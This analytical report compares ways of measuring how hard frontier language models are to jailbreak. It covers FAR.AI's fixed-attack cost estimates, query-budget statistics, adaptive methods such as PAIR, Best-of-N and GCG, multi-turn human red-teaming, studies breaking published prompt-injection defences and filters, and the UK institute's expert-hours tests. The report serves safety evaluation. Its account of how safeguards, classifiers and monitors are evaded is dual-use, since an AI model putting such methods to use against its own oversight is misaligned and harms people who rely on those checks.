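FAR.AI puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This average is the cost of testing one candidate divided by the share of candidates that are universal. For Gemini, 18 in 1,000 candidates were universal, so testing a candidate cost about $5. For Grok, about one in 16 was universal, so testing a candidate cost about $3.65. Every candidate went through at least 40 queries in the opening test, so a query cost no more than about 13 cents.

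The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. It also says $58 was enough for an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain. The technical results show only that $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the study found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

A simple average counts every jailbreak found as equally useful, but an attacker may need only one and will want to be sure it is reliable. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what a more careful search would take. Their attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Otherwise, the attacker tests it on 103 requests, and the search ends when a candidate passes this second test. They chose 103 because a test of that size has an 80% chance of accepting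 a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works on only 75%.

The appendix also gives less weight to borderline finds. An attack that scored exactly 75% in the study might well fail when the attacker repeats the test, so the researchers' formula counts it as roughly a third of a find.

A further correction accounts for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one trick amount to one weakness, which an attacker searching at random is less likely to find than any one of ten unrelated weaknesses. The researchers measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the pair, leaving out any block that every candidate contains. Suppose a search finds two equally reliable jailbreaks of three blocks each, with two blocks in common. The pair has four different blocks, so the overlap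 is 2/4 and the correction multiplies the estimated cost by 1.5. For two such jailbreaks, the multiplier ranges from 1 with no overlap to 2 with complete overlap.

The next table gives the corrected costs. The "blind" columns leave out the quick check.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with quick check | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
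| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Under the corrected method, the cyber figure for Grok 4.5 rises from the simple average of $24 to $206, more than eight times as much. Where jailbreaks exist, skipping the quick check multiplies the cost by about 5 to 11. The dollar amounts therefore depend heavily on how the attacker searches and how much proof they want, but the order of the models is much more stable. The researchers varied the universality threshold, the length of both tests and the discount for borderline finds, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

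All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including the building blocks and the program that combines them. For anyone else, Timm and colleagues offer the figures as a relative measure of difficulty, not an absolute price. The formula also leaves out accounts that a developer closes during a search, which could matter for an attacker who sends thousands of harmful queries.

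However, the estimates could be too high for a skilled attacker. Someone drawing at random from the expert's 500 attacks would need fewer than three candidates per find on either of the models that broke. Each candidate would need more testing on average, because more would reach the longer stages, but the total amount of testing would probably still be much lower.

### What zero finds can prove

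The same division does not work for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the search found no universal jailbreaks for them. The search still gives some evidence of how rare universal jailbreaks are among the possible combinations. If a share h of these combinations is universal, the chance that 1,000 random draws include none is (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Universal share of all combinations | Chance of no finds in 1,000 draws |
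|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% |

A share of 1% would almost never produce the result, but a share of 0.1% would produce it more than a third of the time. Statisticians usually rule out any share that would produce the result less than 5% of the time, which gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000. This is the "rule of three", which says that after n independent trials with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

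At that limit an attacker would need to try about 330 candidates on average to find one that works, which would cost about $1,700 at the $5 per candidate implied for Gemini. The true share could be much smaller, and if it is zero, searching these combinations would never succeed. The calculation therefore gives a lower bound on the average cost but no upper bound.

The lower bound still allows for many universal jailbreaks. If they made up 0.3% of the more than 100 million combinations, there would be about 300,000 that the 1,000 draws missed. The bound also applies only to the average, and some attackers would succeed sooner. At that share, about one attacker in four would find a universal jailbreak within the first hundred candidates, for roughly $500.

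Timm and colleagues report a much higher bound of $14,200. Part of the difference may come from more expensive queries, but the figure is hard to derive from their published formula. They give the same bound for all four models wherever random search found nothing, although query prices differ between models. The bound also rises only from $13,900 to $14,200 when the quick check grows from one request per candidate to 30. If almost every candidate fails that check, the longer version should cost about 30 times as much under their formula. The figure presumably rests on some further assumption, so it is safer to treat it as a rough estimate.

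FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold is based on comparing $58 with this bound. The number of finds alone supports a smaller minimum gap. Random search needed about 16 candidates per find on Grok 4.5 and at least roughly 330 on the models it did not break, or at least 21 times as many. The same comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a gap of at least six times. The real gaps could be far larger, but 1,000 draws are too few to show it.

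The expert's 500 attacks are not a random sample, so their failure doesn't bound the share of working combinations in the same way. It shows that the attacks one experienced person chose without feedback did not break either model.

### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably getting dangerous help in the five domains. The standard covers only static attacks, and developers can meet it with publicly described defences that their competitors already use.

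Failing the standard is strong evidence of a weakness in the safeguards. A single universal jailbreak proves that the weakness exists, and a low-effort automated search over mostly public techniques was enough to find one. Two other models withstood the same 1,500 attacks, so the developer can't easily argue that the problem is beyond current engineering. The failure does not prove that the model would help anyone cause harm, because the test does not establish whether the answers are accurate.

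Passing proves much less, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the suite is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Passing does not rule out the kind of jailbreak that Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find through hours of skilled work.

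A standard built on fixed attacks can also lose value as developers learn what is in it. A developer might train a model to recognise these 67 blocks without making it more robust to anything else. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the standard as techniques change, which should reduce the problem. The July results also become outdated quickly. For instance, they do not cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026.

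### Other tests with prepared prompts

The leaderboard counts only failures to block harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic's service, for example, blocked every plain harmful request before Claude Fable 5 could generate an answer, but the leaderboard has no matching set of harmless requests to show how many of those it would also have blocked. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on subjects including weapons, terrorism and financial crime, addresses this by pairing each prompt with a harmless one. Models get one score for how much risky content they produce and another for how often they refuse the harmless prompts.

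Fixed requests can also show which safeguard is blocking harmful requests if the developer lets testers switch some safeguards off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes giving several versions of the model a set of biological requests about evading screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused. An early version without the external classifiers rarely refused, so the model's own refusal training was contributing little on these requests. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

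Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gathers attacks through public competitions and uses them in its benchmarks. Its reports from November 2026 put that chance at 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 tries would turn a 1.4% chance into about 50%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the company also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A low success rate per attempt is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak, because attacks can occasionally succeed on scattered requests without any single method working on 75% of them.

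Single-message and multi-turn tests can rank models differently. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers sent about 30,000 single-message prompts to 15 closed models and also ran multi-turn attacks. Single-message attacks succeeded only a few per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with about 18% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest attack success rate of all the models in multi-turn conversations, about 8%.

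People working by hand can succeed with much the same public techniques. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available in spring 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that all four refused at first. The investigators then tried known jailbreak techniques, including gradual escalation over a conversation, and got an attack plan from every one in under 12 hours. The models were older than those on the leaderboard, and the investigators needed only one plan from each, not a jailbreak that worked on most requests. They could also keep trying after a refusal, whereas FAR.AI's fixed attacks could continue only with messages written in advance.

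## What adaptive attacks add

An adaptive attacker can change the attack after each refusal and continue until something works or the query budget runs out. This usually makes adaptive attacks stronger than fixed ones, but their results are harder to interpret because the success rate depends on how long the attacker kept trying.

### The shared loop

Adaptive attacks range from a person typing in a chat window to software that runs for days, but nearly all repeat four steps. The attacker proposes an input, observes the target's response, scores how close that response came to the goal, and revises the input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this loop as the structure shared by most adaptive attacks on language models.

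Feedback about partial progress can greatly reduce the number of tries someone needs to find a solution. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and someone who learns only whether it has opened will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the same person needs at most 40 tries, because they can solve one dial at a time.

An adaptive attacker gains more when the target reveals more. The attacker learns almost nothing from a service that returns the same refusal every time, but can use a partial answer or a filter's numerical score to tell whether an attempt got closer. When Nasr and colleagues ran one of their automated attacks against a defence called Data Sentinel, its first proposals all scored about equally badly, which left it little to work with. Once a few attempts got partly through, it refined them quickly and settled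 on one that worked. Against other defences, the same attack's score rose gradually from the start.

Feedback helps even when the attacker can't write new jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* tested attackers who could only choose from a list of existing ones. When the best 60 were removed, leaving the ten weakest, an attacker who chose blindly succeeded about 20% of the time, averaged over 15 models. Algorithms that used earlier results to learn which jailbreak to choose succeeded about 50% of the time.

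The loop can also go wrong if the score is a poor measure of success. In one test, Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker raised its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, which showed nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Four kinds of adaptive attack

A person working over multiple turns needs only an ordinary chat account and some skill at working out what caused a refusal. They may need very few queries. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published 537 successful conversations by experienced red-teamers. These contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each, though that average excludes failed attempts.

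A language model can also play the attacker, so that software supplies most of the skill. PAIR, an early method of this kind from 2023, needs black-box access and a helper model, and its developers put "twenty queries" in the title of their paper. Later versions are more elaborate. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case, or 160 attempts, and retrained it on the results as it went. Setting up such an attack takes some knowledge of machine learning.

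Repeated random variation needs the least skill but a great many queries. The attacker sends randomly altered versions of one request until the model answers. The method is barely adaptive because the attacker learns only whether each try worked. Hughes, Price and colleagues used up to 10,000 tries per request with black-box access in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024).

Attacks that search using the model's internals need white-box access, computing power and considerable technical skill. The best-known method, GCG, dates from 2023. It tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, so producing one short string of text takes 256,000 evaluations. Someone with a downloaded model can run these evaluations privately. Nasr and colleagues still consider such methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

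Other methods need only grey-box access. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one that uses the model's next-word probabilities.

It is less clear how much the extra turns of a conversation contribute. *AutoAdv* (2025), which uses a language model as the attacker, reports a success rate of 86% within five turns, compared with 35% for a single turn. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. But according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a multi-turn method may do better simply because it has a larger search budget. *M2S* (2025) condensed successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which worked about as well as the original conversations and sometimes better. If that holds generally, extra turns mainly help an attacker find a jailbreak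 and matter much less once it has been found.

### The arithmetic of a query budget

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A safeguard that blocks 99.9% of attempts can still fail against an attacker who makes enough of them. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker will succeed about 63% of the time within 1,000 tries, and almost always within 10,000. More generally, if each try has a small chance p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 63% after 1/p tries and about 95% after three times as many.

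Published results often hide this because they average over single tries. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, point out that a persistent attacker needs only the best result out of many. They tested two defences on the same open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests and 100 tries at each. A self-check, in which the model checks its own input, stopped 99.8% of tries, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 tries at each request, however, the self-check had failed on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The self-check let through only about 20 of the 10,000 tries, but these were spread out across requests, while the roughly 440 that passed the classifier were presumably concentrated on a few.

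### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula treats every request as equally hard, but some are harder than others. If each try has a 0.2% chance of success on half of the requests and no chance on the other half, the average chance per try is still 0.1%. But 1,000 tries would then succeed on about 43% of requests instead of 63%, and 10,000 tries on only 50%. A long run of failures is evidence that the attacker has picked a hard request, so the next try has a lower than average chance of success.

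Hughes and colleagues found that some requests are harder than others on almost any model. They ranked requests by how many tries each one took, and for most pairs of models the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

Repeated attempts can also be copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues discovered this in their own experiment, where they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model whose settings removed nearly all randomness from its answers, so the 100 attempts were effectively one. They corrected the settings, reran the whole experiment and now recommend counting the distinct responses.

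Other kinds of dependence between tries can help or hurt the attacker. An attacker who learns from refusals should do better on later tries. A developer can reduce the chance of success on later tries to zero by closing the account or patching the weakness.

### How success grows with the number of tries

Hughes and colleagues tested repeated random variation on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They counted a request as broken if any of the allowed tries produced relevant harmful information, even if incomplete, and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. The table gives the share of requests broken on four models from 2024 and the reported cost of the longest run.

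| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Cost at 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though the team had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. Many of the successes came early. The first 100 tries against GPT-4o succeeded on about half of the requests and cost about $9, including the cost of running the model that graded the answers.

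The success rate grows much more slowly with more tries than the simple formula predicts. If every request had been equally hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a method that succeeded on 41% of them in 100 tries would have succeeded on 99.5% in 1,000, but it actually succeeded on 63%.

Hughes and colleagues describe this slower growth with a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

ASR is the share of requests broken within N tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side falls to zero as ASR approaches 100%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results at 100 and 10,000 tries give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. The formula then predicts an ASR of 62.5% at 1,000 tries, close to the observed 62.7%. Each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the left side.

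Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how this pattern can arise. They reanalysed the same data and found that the simple formula holds for each request, so the failure rate on any one request falls exponentially. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because a few very hard requests account for most of the failures that remain.

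If the chances of success per try are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average failure rate after k tries is 1/(k + 1). After 99 tries it is still 1%, and almost all the remaining failures are requests with chances close to zero. If every request had a 50% chance instead, almost none would still fail after 99 tries. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the number of requests with a very small chance p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard requests, and attacks on it improved faster than any power law.

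A power law would let testers forecast how often an attacker with more resources would succeed. Hughes and colleagues fitted one to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models against which attacks ended up succeeding most often.

According to more recent work, the exponent may not be constant. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), which includes tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, derives a power law for attacks that only slightly shift the odds of a harmful answer and exponential improvement for attacks that shift them strongly. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent drifts upward as the number of tries grows, and that the apparent switch to exponential improvement could come from using a finite set of requests.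 Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all the other requests in the set, the average behaves like the hardest one.

Biroli tested only five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise inside the model, so the result may not hold for large commercial systems. But an upward drift in the exponent would fit the forecasts that came out too low, and it would mean that developers who extrapolate from a short test with a fixed exponent will underestimate what a patient attacker can do.

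A jailbreak found by random variation may not work reliably when reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again 100 times, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. Someone using such a prompt may need several tries for each answer, so reusing it still takes a little effort.

### Human attackers and automated attacks

In 2024, Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared how well skilled people and automated attacks broke the same defences. They tested four methods of hardening a model against jailbreaks, all applied to Llama 3 8B, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. None of the systems had filters around the model.

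The human attackers used a black-box chat interface with no limit on turns. Most had tested at least three leading language models before release. One person worked on each request for up to 30 minutes. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second person started again without seeing it, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A language model then checked the jailbreaks the reviewers approved.

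The six automated attacks each used a single turn of conversation. Four had black-box access, and two had white-box access, which gave them more access than the humans had. Li and colleagues also calculated a combined score, counting a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

On the three defences with public code, the humans succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more requests than all six automated attacks combined. The fourth defence, Cygnet, was a closed commercial system whose developers had reported that automated attacks never succeeded. The humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests against it. Successful human attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn.

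The study does not isolate the effect of adaptation. Several of the automated methods, including PAIR and GCG, were also adaptive, but they ran with default settings and could not attack over a multi-turn conversation. The human attackers had more turns, more skill and sometimes help from a second or third person, and any of these could account for part of the gap. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two rates. The study does show that a near-zero success rate for automated attacks was a poor guide to how well a defence would withstand half an hour of skilled work.

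Li and colleagues also asked the red-teamers to recover knowledge of hazardous biology, using 43 questions, from a model that developers had trained to forget it. Few of the red-teamers had studied the subject, and they struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them work for 240 hours in total. They still outperformed the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, but they succeeded less often than on any of the HarmBench tests. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the field to recover highly technical knowledge.

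Hughes and colleagues later reached a similar result on Cygnet by randomly varying their requests. They succeeded on 67% of the requests, with up to 6,000 tries each, after adjusting the system's standing instructions. The two studies used different requests and criteria for success, but they suggest that an attacker can partly replace skill with more queries.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues tested whether 12 published defences would survive an attacker who knew about them and adapted. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack that seemed most likely to beat it. The table shows the share of test cases on which their automated attacks succeeded.

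| Type of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON, 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

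Fixed attacks had made these defenses look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Iterative search has also defeated deployed classifiers such as Model Armor, a commercial Google product.

Information about how the MELON safeguard works made the automated attack on it more successful. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases without that information, and in 95% once the researchers supplied the published description and the code.

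The team also ran a public contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants collectively beat every challenge. In a direct comparison on a subset of the challenges, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in all of them. The participants' 100% combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it may be that no single participant came close to it.

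These tests used jailbreaks against only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, and prompt injections against the other ten. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's interests. The two problems are similar enough for the same search methods to work on both, but a 95% success rate at prompt injection does not measure how often the same system would help someone make a weapon.

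The attackers also had information that an ordinary customer would lack. The automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after each try, and the attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers used the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. These count as grey-box attacks in this report. But Circuit Breakers had already done badly under black-box conditions, where Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 52% of requests with 10,000 random variations of each.

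### Unknown strength

A defence's 99% block rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how different an attack would have to be from that set to succeed. For the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, a small difference was often enough. Developers often make the problem worse by testing a defence on the same kinds of known attacks they used to build it. Nasr and colleagues observe that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

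Even the result for the fixed attacks may not hold when the system is in use. Park and colleagues prepared jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then sent the same jailbreaks after changing only the system prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to behave. The new prompts described ordinary personality traits and had nothing to do with safety. On Llama 2 7B, one attack's success rate rose from 2% of requests to 58%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a different attack's success rate fell from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the new prompts made the attack more successful than it was by default.

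A defence tested only on fixed attacks may also hold against adaptive ones, but nobody has checked. It may be worth having even if it doesn't. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and most people who paste in a copied prompt probably won't spend days refining it.

### Are unlimited queries realistic?

Developers can reply that these tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. A real attacker pays for queries, sees no confidence scores, and may lose the account after a few suspicious requests. On this view, a defence that fails only after thousands of tries in a laboratory might work well in a product.

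Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences work at all, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers commonly make this assumption, arguing that if someone can break a defence with a day's work on rented hardware, its users shouldn't trust it the way they trust good encryption. This standard is reasonable for a defence that claims to solve the problem, but it leaves open how much effort a real attacker would need.

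The reply is strongest against random variation. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after 100 tries. Each account then has about a 10% chance of succeeding, so an attacker needs 10 or 11 accounts on average. If the limit is ten tries, the average rises to about 100. The expected number of tries is 1,000 in both cases, so the ban works by making the attacker obtain new accounts. It achieves little if accounts are free and anonymous.

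Limiting attempts and banning accounts is much less effective against skilled people. The successful conversations in the Scale AI study averaged about five prompts, so a limit of 100 tries would hardly have affected them. Unlike someone who varies a prompt at random, an attacker who learns from each refusal still has that knowledge after losing an account. Account bans also do not apply to a model that the attacker has downloaded.

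The disagreement would matter less if testers reported success rates for several limits on the number of tries, as Hughes and colleagues did. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, their attack succeeded on 11% of requests within 100 tries and on 50% within 10,000. The figure that describes the risk depends on how many tries the developer would let someone make.

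## Measuring safeguards by hours of expert work

Some testers fix the standard of success in advance and record how long it takes to reach it, instead of counting successes within a set number of tries. Skilled red-teamers attack a system until they find a universal jailbreak. The time they spend is the system's score, and a longer time means a stronger safeguard.

### What stops the clock

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find what it calls a strong universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must work across a range of malicious requests, and the model's answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This time reflects the effort of finding a jailbreak, not the effort of using it afterward.

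The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model family, gives a further reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks when the threat is a cyberattack. Meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. Suppose each turn has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards and an attack needs 100 turns. If one blocked turn ends the attempt, only about 0.6% of attempts will succeed (0.95¹⁰⁰). But if the attacker can retry blocked turns, the attack takes about 105 tries in total. The effort rises exponentially only when a block destroys the work so far or gets the account closed. In either case, blocks are much less of a problem for an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

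### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's best-known result compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Both tests targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system. The second system required more than seven hours and a newly invented jailbreak. The second attack took about 40 times as long to develop as the first and worked about as well. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop something similar.

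The institute links the progress to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks and to additional layers of safeguards at several companies, including new training techniques and real-time monitoring. The comparison records how often the models complied, but the institute warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because it doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

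Progress also varies by system and subject. Even among very recent releases, the institute found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Open-weight models could be broken about as quickly as the less well-defended closed ones.

The same model can also be much harder to break on one subject than on another. The institute's experts often took far longer to find jailbreaks for biological misuse than for other kinds of harm. One reason is that a developer may build a monitoring model for a single subject, which leaves the others with less protection. Another is that some subjects have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying many legitimate customers. This is harder in cybersecurity, because people who repair software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it.

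OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. On difficult test cases it assembled, the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. The two sets may not be equally hard, so the size of the gap means little. Coverage can be uneven even within one subject, and the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, even though one might expect them to be better at recognising what a user is trying to do. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness.

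This figure comes from attack success rates rather than expert hours, and the competition tested AI agents, so it doesn't show directly that capability has no effect on how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model. The institute suggests that a more capable model might even be easier to break, because the attacker and the model may be able to communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

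### Cyber jailbreaks in 2026

When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, it developed a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the fix. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the system before the change, and the changed version might have taken hours or weeks to jailbreak.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds. It reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and the institute attacked it again. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks that the model carries out by itself, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They also appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. By the launch in July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and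 block the specific jailbreaks reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The repeated rounds are more informative than a single measurement of time would be. If OpenAI's changes had removed the underlying weakness, a later round should have failed to produce a jailbreak, but every round produced one. The changes may still have made each new jailbreak harder to find, but we can't tell because OpenAI doesn't give the hours for each round.

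### What inside access gave the testers

The institute had help that a real attacker would not have. It could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, and it saw the classifiers' labels as it worked.

That information is valuable because the safeguards have several layers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, is trained to refuse harmful requests. As it writes an answer, a classifier checks its internal activity and can pause the text while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. Another fast classifier scans conversations for sensitive subjects and passes anything it flags to a slower monitoring model, which reasons about the answer and can block it. A tester can see from the labels which layer stopped an attempt, and can get a good idea of why from the monitor's reasoning.

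For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI says it gave the institute even more access. The testers got unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off certain protections so that the testers could probe one part of the system at a time. The team included specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI.

As with any grey-box test, the hours do not apply to an attacker with an ordinary account, and nobody has published a rate for converting them. The institute's cyber results do show that the weaknesses exist and that well-informed experts can find them quickly.

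### 700,000 hours of machine time

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A GPU-hour here is an hour of work by a processor equivalent to an A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. One such chip would need about 80 years to do this much work, and a thousand would need about a month.

OpenAI evaluated the search's results on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of actions. With the safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from the search, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after further repairs.

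That zero applies to one known attack on a system that OpenAI had repaired with this attack in mind. It doesn't show how long a person would need to find a different one. The institute's experts did find different ones, often within hours. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI doesn't say which of the institute's rounds came before or after the automated search, or how far the institute itself relied on automation. Still, it suggests that no number of machine hours can substitute for expert hours. A search program may spend most of its time on variations of ideas that a person would drop after a few tries.

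Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, with much the same inside information as the institute. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it does not report how many universal jailbreaks they found or how many hours they worked.

### One model, two verdicts

In the same month as the launch, FAR.AI published its test of 1,500 fixed attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two models on which none of the attacks was universal. Within a few weeks, readers could see both this result and the finding that the model had been broken in every round.

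Both findings can be true because FAR.AI tested whether any of 1,500 prepared attacks would work, while the institute tested whether skilled people could make one that did. A safeguard can block all 1,500 and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody had thought of when the list was written.

| | FAR.AI's test | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | prepared in advance, never changed | developed during the test |
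| Access | the model's answers only | policies, classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning |
| Domain of the result | five domains, including cyber | cyber |
| Tasks | separate harmful requests | long tasks as well as requests |
| Standard for "universal" | more than 75% of the requests in a domain | no published percentage |
| Version tested | probably the released product | successive versions during testing |

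Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. For example, FAR.AI probably attacked a system that already included repairs prompted by the institute, because it ran its tests in June and July and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Those repairs might have stopped some of the 1,500 attacks. The two tests also overlap only in part, because the institute's published findings on GPT-5.6 cover cyber misuse but not the other four domains.

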